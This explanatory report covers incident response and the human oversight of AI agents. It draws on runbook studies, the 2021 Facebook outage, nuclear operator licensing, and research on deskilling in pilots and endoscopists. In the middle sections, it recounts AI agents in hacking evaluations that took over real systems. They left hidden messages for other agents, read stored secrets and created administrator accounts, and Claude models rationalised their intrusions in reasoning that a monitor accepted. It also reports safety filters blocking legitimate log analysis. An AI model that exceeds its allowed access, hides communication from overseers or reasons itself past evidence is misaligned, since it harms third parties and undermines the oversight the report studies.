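The team tries to limit the damage before it fully understands the cause. Google estimates that about 70 per cent of outages come from changes to a live system, so undoing the latest change is often a good first move. Diagnosis tends to take longer than repair, according to research cited in *TSG Suggester* (2026). Once the service is running again, the engineers write a postmortem, which explains what happened and what to change without blaming individuals. Google's incident management guide recommends agreeing deadlines for those changes, which compete with new features for the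 team's time.

### How much runbooks help

The best-known estimate of how much runbooks help comes from Google's introductory chapter, which claims that writing down good practice in advance makes repairs roughly three times as fast as "winging it". A 90-minute repair would then take about 30 minutes. The author, a vice president who founded Google's reliability team, bases this on what "we have found" and gives no data or source. The author also prefers a "practiced" engineer with a runbook to a talented generalist, so practice may account for some of the gain.

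Studies of real incidents give similar figures. *Nissist* (2024) analysed about 1,000 severe incidents in cloud services and found that those with a written guide took 60 per cent less time on average. At Microsoft, *AutoTSG* (2022) found that incidents took significantly less time when engineers had clicked through to a guide. *FixItFlow* (2026), also from Microsoft, found statistical support for the same link in the two most severe classes of incident.

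These studies compared incidents that happened to have a guide with incidents that didn't, and the two groups probably differ in other ways. Suppose familiar faults take an hour to repair whether or not anyone opens a guide, and new faults take two and a half hours. If guides exist only for the familiar faults, incidents with guides will be 60 per cent shorter even though the guides save no time. Guides very likely do help, but these comparisons don't establish that they make repairs "three times as fast".

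Runbooks fail on new faults because people write them for kinds of fault they already know. *StepFly* (Mao and Li, 2025) describes a real guide for diagnosing drops in a service's availability, in which one path ends without a diagnosis and the engineer has to investigate unaided. Guides can also fail on familiar faults. *AutoTSG* examined more than 400 comments from Microsoft developers and found guides that were incomplete, wrong, out of date or empty. *TSG Suggester* cites a study in which engineers spent a substantial share of the repair time finding the right guide.

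Still, much of what these guides contain is unsuitable for memorizing. The first step in Mao and Li's example is a 51-line database query.

Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a training chapter from the same book, shows how one team divides knowledge between memory and documents. Trainees on the Google Search team work through a checklist for each part of the system. For one server, they have to know where it runs, how to undo a release, and which of the services it calls are critical and why. They read the instructions for putting out a new release in a document. This fits the time test, because a bad release often has to be undone right away, whereas a new one can usually wait. The chapter also warns against training people only on procedures and playbooks, since they will have to improvise when standard procedures break down. All of this is experienced practitioners' judgement,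 and the chapter doesn't compare the results with those of teams that train differently.

### When an outage takes the tools with it

On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres. A program that should have blocked the command had a bug, according to Facebook (2021). The company's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, then disconnected themselves from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centres.

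Facebook engineers could not connect to the data centres remotely, even through the backup network. The loss of DNS also disabled many of the tools they normally used to investigate outages. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that staff lost their internal communication tools too. Facebook doesn't mention runbooks, but any without a printed or local copy would probably have been unavailable as well. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) puts the outage at about six hours.

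Facebook had to send people to its data centres, which are hard to enter and contain hardware designed to be hard to alter. Memorised knowledge could not have removed that delay, but experience helped with the recovery. Switching everything on at once could have caused new crashes, and power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, so a sudden return could have endangered the electrical systems. The engineers had practised bringing services back in "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a service, data centre or whole region offline. Facebook credits these drills for a recovery without further widespread failures, although no drill had simulated the loss of the entire network between data centres.

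AI assistants are also sometimes unavailable. Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast*, a blog post about software reliability, notes that Claude Code had dropped to "one nine" of availability over 60 days, which means at least 90 but less than 99 per cent, or between 14 and 144 hours of disruption. ilert's *Postmortem Library* describes an OpenAI outage on 19 July 2026 in which a database behind a shared identity service failed, affecting both ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. A company that relies on one provider for its agent and its chat assistant could lose both at once.

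An assistant can be running normally and still be of no use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes such a case at the company, a platform for sharing AI models and data, after an intrusion in July. Its responders tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The responders switched to an open model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They advise other companies to have such a model tested and ready in advance.

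### An alert that did not lead to a stop

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing. The tests ran with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, before breaking into Hugging Face, the agents took down Artifactory, a live OpenAI service that supplied software packages to the company's research systems. The agents had a coding agent's usual tools, including a command line and Python, though they weren't writing software for the company.

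People at OpenAI had seen warning signs. In late May, one team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents in Artifactory, and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and on 4 July their heavy use made it unavailable.

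On 5 July, responders discovered the intrusion, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' message board. Other staff had come across it in May and June, but the leaders had no reason to ask about it.

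Another alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and had created a new administrator account. Responders spent at least part of the delay investigating, since they only later connected the alert to the hacking tests.

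OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff advised against a stop in June. They may have lacked the authority, or thought the activity was harmless inside a test environment. They had already traced the activity to the right test, so better diagnosis would probably not have changed their advice. A clear rule that agents probing the network must be stopped might have. OpenAI now plans to specify which behaviours require escalation and who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

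### Tests with an open internet connection

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems while looking for fictional targets.

The people running these tests believed that the environment had no internet access, and they told the models so in their instructions. An outside company, Irregular, had supplied the environment. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

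Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next. But the earliest had happened about three months before, in April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The first search also missed some records. According to Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026, it found a fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened in January. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no others as serious.

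Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

People had plenty of time to step in during Anthropic's tests, because the runs involved in the incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored only some high-risk tests as they ran, and had generally reviewed just a sample of records afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs. If someone had checked one record in every hundred at random, the chance of including any of the six would have been about 6 per cent.

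A better memory would not have helped the testers, because what they remembered about the environment was wrong. They could have discovered the mistake by trying to open a public website from inside the environment. Anthropic now wants every tester to verify that the environment is isolated before each evaluation. It has also built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Overseers of any agent should know which of its supposed limits someone has tested.

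Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, it wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. When Anthropic tried out an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning, the monitor also accepted that reasoning in the most worrying case. This is one more reason to start an investigation with network and database logs rather than the agent's own account.

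### The night on call, minute by minute

The on-call engineer for the payment service faces several of these problems in much less time. In this invented timetable, the engineer has the laptop open at 3:00, and the agent's change to the payment table will go through at 3:02.

| Time | What the engineer does | Needed from memory | Can be looked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:00:00 | Reads the alert and the agent's summary | Refunds use the same table, and some changes are irreversible | Nothing in time |
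| 3:00:30 | Opens the runbook, which takes 90 seconds to load, and decides to stop the agent | An on-call engineer may do this without asking | Nothing in time |
| 3:00:45 | Finishes stopping the agent and its pending change | The stop command and what it covers | Nothing in time |
| 3:01 | Checks that the change has not run | The database keeps a log that the agent can't edit | The query, if saved on the laptop |
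| 3:02 | Finds out what else has stopped | The agent may have had other jobs | The list of jobs |
| 3:04 | Calls the incident lead | When to ask for help | The number, on a printed card |
| 3:06 | Saves the evidence | Copy records before restarting anything | Which records to copy |
| 3:10 | Revokes the agent's credentials | They still work after the agent stops | The list of credentials |
| 3:15 | Looks for the original fault | Roughly how the payment system fits together | Error messages, logs and the runbook |
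| 3:50 | Restores payments in stages | A sudden restart can cause a second failure | The order and the pace |

The engineer needs to know in advance that they are allowed to stop the agent. After reading the summary, they have only 90 seconds left, and waking a manager would probably take longer. OpenAI's experience in June shows that an alert can reach the right people without leading to a stop, but it doesn't prove that unclear authority was the cause. Giving whoever is on call standing permission to stop the agent is therefore a practitioner's recommendation that hasn't been tested.

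Delaying a fix does fairly little added harm in this case, because payments are already failing. If the shop's 3,000 payments a night are spread over ten hours, it takes about five a minute, so delaying a good fix by ten minutes would affect about 50 payments. A bad change to the table, however, could damage every customer's records.

The case for memorising the stop command rests on the simple arithmetic of the time test, but the evidence about recalling emergency steps comes from pilots, not from people overseeing AI agents. The engineer also has to know what the command covers. If the agent has already passed its change to a scheduling program, pausing the agent won't cancel the change. The company can help by providing a single command that pauses the agent and cancels the change.

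The agent may have other duties, such as restarting the payment program whenever it crashes, and someone will have to take these over when the agent is stopped. The engineer can look up the full list once the runbook has loaded, but should know beforehand whether stopping the agent abruptly could do serious damage, for example by leaving a table half changed. This advice is also a matter of judgement. Similarly, trainees following Google's checklist learn which services are critical before they go on call.

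There is better evidence that the engineer should remember to replace exposed keys as well as close accounts. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to give themselves new administrator access. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this, because anyone with the key could create another account. The engineer can look up which keys to replace and which accounts to close. Some credentials may be shared, so revoking one could cut off other programs too. At OpenAI, for example, many research jobs used the same Artifactory credential. If the agent might still be acting through another route, the engineer should revoke its access before saving the evidence.

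Saved records can matter in ways that responders don't foresee. OpenAI's team preserved files that the agents had stored with an outside company and found Hugging Face credentials among them, which helped connect two incidents that the companies had been investigating separately. The engineer only has to remember to copy records before restarting or rebuilding anything. A script could copy the right ones automatically, which would be more reliable than relying on memory during an incident.

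The outages at Facebook and OpenAI are good evidence that responders can lose their internal tools or their AI assistant. No study in this area compares teams with and without a printed contact card, but a card costs almost nothing. It should list phone numbers for the incident lead and someone who knows the payment database, and the engineer should keep it somewhere they can reach without the company's network. After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

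By 3:15 the engineer has time to read the runbook. If they finish it without a diagnosis, the fault may be new, and it's time to call the person who knows the database best.

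## How does nuclear licensing decide what operators must know from memory?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent decades deciding what reactor operators must know from memory. It licenses everyone who works the controls of an American power reactor, and applicants must pass a written examination mostly without reference material. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), which collects its replies to industry questions and complaints, shows what applicants must memorize and why.

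### What the examination contains

Reactor operators work the controls, and senior reactor operators direct the operators. The operators' examination has 75 multiple-choice questions, and candidates for the senior licence answer another 25. The pass mark is 80 per cent, so an operator can get 15 of the 75 wrong and still pass. Candidates also take a practical test, partly in a simulator.

The NRC describes the written part as closed-book, but every candidate receives a sheet of equations and the steam tables, which give the temperature at which water boils at each pressure. Examiners can also supply diagrams or extracts from procedures for about four of the 75 questions and five or six of the extra 25 that senior candidates answer. Senior candidates get more because supervisors rely more on documents. The NRC treats these numbers as guidance rather than firm limits. It published them after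 someone reported hearing from examiners that up to half of the senior questions could come with references.

Examiners may not ask questions that candidates can answer just by finding the right line in the material provided. For example, an examiner could not hand out a table of tank pressures and ask for the minimum pressure in one tank, but could supply the same table with a set of instrument readings and ask what the crew should do next.

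The NRC's *§ 55.41 Written examination* lists 14 subjects for operators, including reactor physics, emergency systems, radiation alarms and heat transfer. Exam writers choose topics from an NRC catalogue partly at random, so candidates can't safely skip any topic. The writers may drop a topic because it has a low importance rating or doesn't apply to the plant, but not because the plant's owner forgot to teach it. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* also suggests checking whether someone who couldn't answer a given question could still do the job safely and effectively.

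Some of the NRC's sample questions test whether candidates know where to look up information. For example, the NRC suggests asking which computer program gives a valve's location. An operator who remembers the program can find any valve in the plant.

### Actions due within an hour

A plant's technical specifications are the part of its licence that limits how the crew may run it. They list the equipment that must be working and what the crew must do, and how soon, when any of it fails.

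Every operator must know from memory the basic requirements and when they apply. They must also know the actions due within an hour and enough background to apply them. The NRC does not test ordinary operators on actions with longer deadlines, which leaves those to senior operators and the written document.

The NRC illustrates this with accumulators, tanks of water that nitrogen gas keeps under pressure. If a pipe breaks and the pressure in the reactor falls, the gas pushes the water into the reactor without a pump. The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and so helps keep the nuclear reaction shut down.

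An ordinary operator has to know that the accumulators must be working while the reactor is in certain states. The NRC also expects operators to know the detailed conditions that make an accumulator count as working, although they would not generally have to remember such details. They need them here because when two or more accumulators fail to meet the conditions, the crew must immediately follow a general rule that leads to shutting the reactor down. To count as working, an accumulator must have its water volume, boron concentration and nitrogen pressure within their limits, and the valve between it and the reactor must be fully open. At reactor pressures above 1,000 pounds per square inch, the valve must also have no electrical power, so that it can't close by accident.

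Suppose one accumulator is low on nitrogen and another's valve is only partly open. Both tanks are full of water, so nothing looks urgent. An operator who knows the conditions counts both accumulators as failed and alerts the crew at once, while one who doesn't might note two minor faults for the next shift.

This rule makes more sense as a safeguard against operators not realizing there is anything to look up than as a way to save time. An hour is far longer than anyone needs to open a manual, so search time can't justify it. An operator who remembers that two failed accumulators call for immediate action knows to open the specifications, where the exact steps are listed. The NRC's reply gives no reason for choosing an hour rather than ten minutes or a whole shift.

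The NRC also divides the knowledge between the two jobs, so nobody on the crew has to carry all of it.

| | Every operator | Senior operators as well |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specifications | Basic requirements, when they apply, safety limits, and actions due within an hour | How to apply the other actions, and the reasons behind them |
| Emergency procedures | The main signs that call for one, its immediate steps and its overall strategy | Enough of the detail to choose a procedure and move from one to another |

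Senior operators need to know the reasons for rules because following a rule to the letter can be a mistake. At one plant, the crew must immediately stop moving used fuel if the water in the storage pool is too low. The official explanation of the rule allows the crew to first finish moving a fuel assembly to a safe position. A senior operator who remembered only the rule might leave the assembly hanging from a crane.

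### The objection that nobody should run a plant from memory

One questioner complained that technical specifications are too complicated to memorise, and did not want operators to spend valuable time learning them or to run a plant from memory. The NRC replied that it doesn't want either. It expects operators to recognise the conditions that bring a requirement into force and the immediate actions that follow, and senior operators to recognise the reasons too.

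This reply largely meets the objection, but it also shows a weakness of the multiple-choice test, which checks only whether candidates recognize the right action. An operator at a control panel may have to recall it, so the practical test has to cover recall. The NRC expects operators to take some urgent steps without the procedure in front of them, much as pilots perform memory items. The agency suggests testing whether candidates know the proper way to do this, which may include pausing so that colleagues can object and reading the written step afterwards.

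The NRC responds less convincingly to the complaint that it is contradictory to test administrative rules closed-book when operators would normally look them up at work. It answered that regulations require the examination to cover administrative topics, and that candidates should generally be able to answer such questions from recall or recognition. This gives a legal reason for including the topics, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the rules too quickly to look them up.

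Another questioner asked why the initial examination is closed-book, when operators ought to use every tool they have. The NRC gave two main reasons. Operators may need some information quickly on the job, and they might not be able to find it in time if they had prepared only for open-book tests. Open-book tests also lead candidates to practise finding answers and pay less attention to learning the subject.

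Speed is a good reason to test immediate actions closed-book, but it can't justify testing all 14 subjects that way, because few operators will ever need a fact about heat transfer within seconds. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island suggests a better reason for memorizing such facts.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. John Kemeny, who led the official inquiry, explained the physics in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979). The cooling water is at 500 to 600 degrees Fahrenheit, and only high pressure stops it from boiling, as in a pressure cooker. A tank of water and steam called the pressurizer maintains this pressure.

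Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls. According to the steam tables, it boils at about 650°F at 2,200 pounds per square inch, but at about 545°F at 1,000. Water at 580°F would therefore be liquid at the higher pressure and boil at the lower one. Steam that forms in the reactor can then push water up into the pressurizer, so the pressurizer can look full while the reactor is running short of water.

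The operators had learnt to keep the pressurizer's water level within set limits, and they worried that the whole system was filling with water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that they therefore cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the flow alone, even with the valve stuck open.

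Anyone who compared the temperature and pressure readings with the steam tables could have seen that the water was likely to boil. But someone who believes that a system holds too much water has no reason to look up its boiling point. The operators were generally aware that the cooling water could boil, but they had no specific training about the dangers. Like the pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested, they seem to have had knowledge that did not come to mind when they needed it. That they saw no reason to check the tables is an inference from what they did, but it explains why the NRC can safely give every candidate the tables and still test heat transfer closed-book.

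The President's Commission agreed that the accident at Three Mile Island would have been fairly minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it thought that "operator error" did not explain the fundamental causes. It also found that the NRC had concentrated on accidents in which a large break drains the reactor, although the danger in this one came from a small leak. A regulator that decides what operators must know can only prepare them for accidents it has thought about.

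The NRC's sample questions now cover this kind of accident. In one, a relief valve on the pressurizer opens while the reactor is at full power, and the candidate must choose the right instructions to give. Another is about why operators turn off the main cooling pumps when a small leak has brought the water too close to boiling.

### Do closed-book examinations make people learn more?

Research on medical students only indirectly supports the NRC's claim about study habits, because most of it measures how much references help during the test. *The effect of access to electronic resources during examination* notes that the results are also mixed.

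The type of question probably explains some of the variation. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared 320 second-year medical students who took a closed-book exam in 2019 with 337 who took one at home in 2020 with free use of the internet. Because the groups took the exam in different years and places, any difference in their results may not be due to internet access alone. A review, *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education*, reports that access to references made less difference to questions about understanding or applying an idea. Answers to such questions are harder to find online, especially when time is short.

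*Effect of remote online exam delivery on student experience and performance* found something similar. Online exams with access to references raised scores for fourth-year medical students but not for fifth-year students. The researchers think the fourth-year questions were simpler and so easier to check. But another group used almost the same method and found no change in any year.

These findings fit the NRC's rule about lookup questions fairly well. References help people who lack a fact more than people who don't understand what the fact means. An examiner can therefore supply a reference with a question that requires analysis without giving away much of the answer.

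Employers can also misread higher scores on tests that allow references. In *Comparison of Open-Book and Closed-Book Examinations and Nursing Students' Perceptions* (Joseph, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), 30 nursing students took an open-book test on how to resuscitate a newborn, and 30 others took a closed-book test. The open-book group averaged 13 points and the closed-book group 10. An employer could learn little from these scores about which group could resuscitate a newborn, because nurses can't read a textbook while they do it.

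Prescribing drugs is different, since a doctor usually has time to check a dose. Candidates for the compulsory UK Prescribing Safety Assessment can consult an online guide to medicines during the test. Examiners in medicine, as in nuclear licensing, can choose the type of test to suit the job.

Educators agree more about whether test format affects how people study than about which format is better. Cade, Riou and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of open and closed book test for admission in medical school*, assume that the type of test strongly influences students' learning methods. The NRC fears that open-book tests will make people study less thoroughly, but *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education* credits such tests with discouraging students from memorising superficial facts just for the examination.

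In a fair experiment, researchers would tell one group to expect an open-book test and another to expect a closed-book test. Months later, they would give both groups the same unannounced problems without references. Comparing open-book scores with closed-book scores can't answer the question, because the references raise some of the open-book scores.

The NRC has little direct evidence of its own and has not analysed how well scores on the written examination match performance on the practical test, although it acknowledges that some candidates fail one and do well on the other. This could mean the two tests measure different abilities, as intended, or that the written test is a poor guide to performance at the controls.

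Stronger evidence would be hard to get. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), guidance for new kinds of nuclear plant, explains that the most accurate way to validate a test is to hire every applicant, regardless of score, and see who does the job well. The NRC rules this out because some of them would probably fail, with potentially dangerous results. Comparing scores among working operators is safer, but they have already passed, so their scores vary less and the comparison may understate how useful the test is.

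Licensed operators take further tests that make more use of references. The NRC reasons that the first examination has already established a broad base of knowledge, so later tests can be more specialised. When the NRC itself runs such a retest, the written part is normally open-book, and examiners may not use questions that can be answered from memory alone. Operators must also pass a practical test every year. This arrangement depends on operators retaining the knowledge they showed in a closed-book test, or on the practical tests revealing when they haven't.

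### What could carry over to AI oversight?

The NRC's guidance for new kinds of plant is easier to adapt than its list for existing reactors. A company works out which tasks its operators perform and what each requires. Experts can then rate the tasks for frequency, difficulty, importance and risk. The company uses these ratings to choose what to test, records what it left out and why, and updates its list when equipment, procedures or training change. The NRC expects smaller examinations at plants whose safety depends less on operators.

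A company could do the same for the engineer who oversees a coding agent. Stopping the agent would rate highly for importance and risk, even if the engineer does it only twice a year. Writing a long database query might rate highly for difficulty, but the engineer can usually copy it from the runbook. Stopping the agent belongs in a closed-book test, while writing the query could be part of an open-book exercise.

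The rule about lookup questions would also be easy to apply to AI oversight. An examiner could give the engineer an agent's plan and a list of the programs that use each database table, then ask what might go wrong. The list would be little help to an engineer who doesn't know that refunds matter to this change.

The one-hour limit would transfer less well. An agent can change a live system within minutes, so a list of every action due within an hour might include most of the runbook. A limit of a few minutes would give a list short enough for people to learn. The company could shorten the list further by making the agent wait before any irreversible change.

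Reactors also change much more slowly than AI systems. The NRC added its answer about reference material in December 2008, according to the change record in its *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2009). It added the answer about hour-long deadlines in September 2015, and both questions are still in the 2025 edition. The current examination standards date from 2021, and *Operator Licensing Program Office Update* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the NRC will still be reviewing their effectiveness in 2027. The rules can change faster, and the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) announced plans for two new sets of reactor regulations and a revision of the operator licence rules. However, the physics that operators must understand stays the same when the regulations change.

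Overseers of AI have few facts that stable to learn. A company may replace the model behind its agent several times in the period the NRC takes to review one edition of its standards. Closed-book questions about a particular model's behavior could be out of date before anyone had checked whether they were good questions. It makes more sense to test overseers closed-book on knowledge that usually stays valid when the model changes, such as how to cut off the agent's access.

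The NRC can also draw on a long record of accidents and near misses at similar plants, yet before 1979 it gave too little attention to small leaks. Companies that use AI agents have a much shorter record. Their first lists of what overseers must know from memory will probably leave out something important, so the companies should revise those lists after every serious incident, including incidents at other companies.

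## Does relying on AI weaken the knowledge needed to check it?

A closed-book examination shows what someone knew on one day. The engineer on call might pass one in January, leave nearly every diagnosis to the coding agent until December, and by then be worse at catching the agent's mistakes. Studies of pilots suggest this danger is real for some kinds of knowledge. The evidence from people who work with AI is thinner and partly contradictory.

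### Lost, unformed and unused skill

An overseer who misses an AI's mistake may have lost the skill to catch it, may never have learnt it, or may have it but not be using it. Suppose an agent misdiagnoses failed payments as the result of a slow database, when the cause is an expired security certificate. Ana used to find such causes herself, but she hasn't for a year and no longer remembers where to start. Ben joined the company after the agent arrived and has never traced a fault alone. Carla could find the cause in five minutes, but she has stopped looking closely because the agent is nearly always right.

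Ana's problem is deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls Ben's problem "never-skilling". It also describes "mis-skilling", in which someone learns a flawed skill that looks like the real one, for example by memorising an assistant's mistakes. Researchers usually call Carla's problem complacency.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that managers who diagnose complacency tend to add alerts, while those who diagnose deskilling tend to schedule practice. More alerts might help Carla but would do nothing for Ben, who needs someone to teach him.

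A company could tell the three apart by switching the agent off and telling each engineer that there is a fault to find. Carla would probably find it. Ana and Ben would both fail, and only an earlier test could show that Ana once had the skill. Few studies include both an earlier test and a test under full attention, so results in this area are often hard to classify.

### What pilots keep and what they forget

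In a classic 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they could fly well on instruments, then tested them after four months without any flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls if they had learnt these skills thoroughly. But they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of the steps that remained, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

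Casner and colleagues see the same distinction in the rules for pilots. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone by looking out of the window, but the limit for flying on instruments, which demands more thought, is six months.

Airline pilots today are rarely idle for four months, but they spend much of their time watching automation do the work. Casner and colleagues studied whether watching is enough to maintain their skills. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Another 747 pilot sat beside them and carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

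The pilots' control skills were mostly intact. On the way to the airport, with both the autopilot and the steering guidance off, they left their assigned course on only one of 48 occasions. They missed altitude and speed targets somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the differences could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

Partial automation sometimes led to more errors than no automation. When the pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets while flying by hand with the steering guidance and autothrottle on, but only two with both off. Based on speed errors earlier in the flight, Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle works without the autopilot. Sarter and Woods had found the same weakness two decades earlier.

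The pilots did much worse when Casner and colleagues took away the flight computer and made them navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learnt to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb-out without a significant error. Seven were wrong by two nautical miles or more about where to abandon the landing. Six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

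These pilots had the right information in front of them throughout. They went wrong because they did not check the chart at the right moments to work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. The flight computer normally does this for them. An engineer with a perfect runbook could fail in the same way by losing track of how much of a repair is done.

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that warns of them. In two, one instrument was wrong and others in the cockpit were right. In the third, every airspeed display was wrong.

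| What the 16 pilots did | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | All airspeed displays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed every fault, but about a third did not look at the other altimeters or heading indicators, which would have shown the true reading. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. Seven of the 11 who did check also strayed, which suggests that some checked too late or did not act on what they saw.

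The airspeed fault was harder because the pilots could not trust any display. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen responded by lowering the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13.

Pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues think airlines may have pilots rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would leave them unprepared for different ones.

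Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they began flying automated aircraft, so the study can't show how much skill each had lost. It is reasonable to infer that their navigation skills declined, because all of them reported considerable early training in navigation. Three reported no such training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have had that skill.

### Wandering attention

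About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots to classify what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20 per cent of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight. The share fell to 12 per cent when they flew by hand and to 7 per cent when they flew by hand without the steering guidance.

Casner and colleagues found that pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, which, when squared, means that unrelated thoughts account statistically for about 31 per cent of the variation in navigation errors. The correlation with stall warnings during the airspeed fault was stronger, at 0.76. There was no significant link between unrelated thoughts and errors in holding course, speed or altitude.

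Some researchers suggest that automation gives pilots free time, and that those who spend it following the flight keep their mental skills while those who think about other things lose them. If the same is true of AI, an overseer who works through an agent's decisions should keep their skills better than one who just waits for an alarm.

The correlation doesn't prove this. The researchers didn't control how much pilots' minds wandered, and less capable or less interested pilots might both let their minds wander more and make more mistakes, whatever their habits in earlier years. The researchers also measured pilots' thoughts only on the day of the test, so they had to infer the long-term habit. The measured correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8.

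Momentary distraction probably isn't the main explanation for the navigation errors, because only 5 per cent of the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight when the flight computer was off. It could still have contributed, since a distracted pilot can miss a turn without having lost the skill to navigate. To find out whether the pilots had lost skill or just weren't using it, researchers would have to assign some pilots to follow the automation actively for several months and test everyone before and after.

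### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

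In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without the AI. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

Differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the fall. Patients in the later group were typically three years younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. For more than a third of the patients, they also did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

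The doctors' workload also increased. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors might look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took.

The study included only 19 doctors, so a few unusual results could also have skewed its findings. The detection rate fell by 12 percentage points at the centre where it had initially been highest, at almost 40 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues concede that the rate there may have returned to a more ordinary level after an exceptionally good period.

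*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) relays another objection, that the secondary outcomes did not significantly decline. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by 20 per cent, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the main result, but the number varied too much between patients for the fall to be statistically significant. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, held steady at about six per 100 examinations, but the doctors found only about 90 of them in total, too few to rule out a 20 per cent fall.

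Even on days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before they had any AI. That difference could be due to chance, but a heavier workload or healthier patients would also lower the rate in the later period, whether the AI was on or off.

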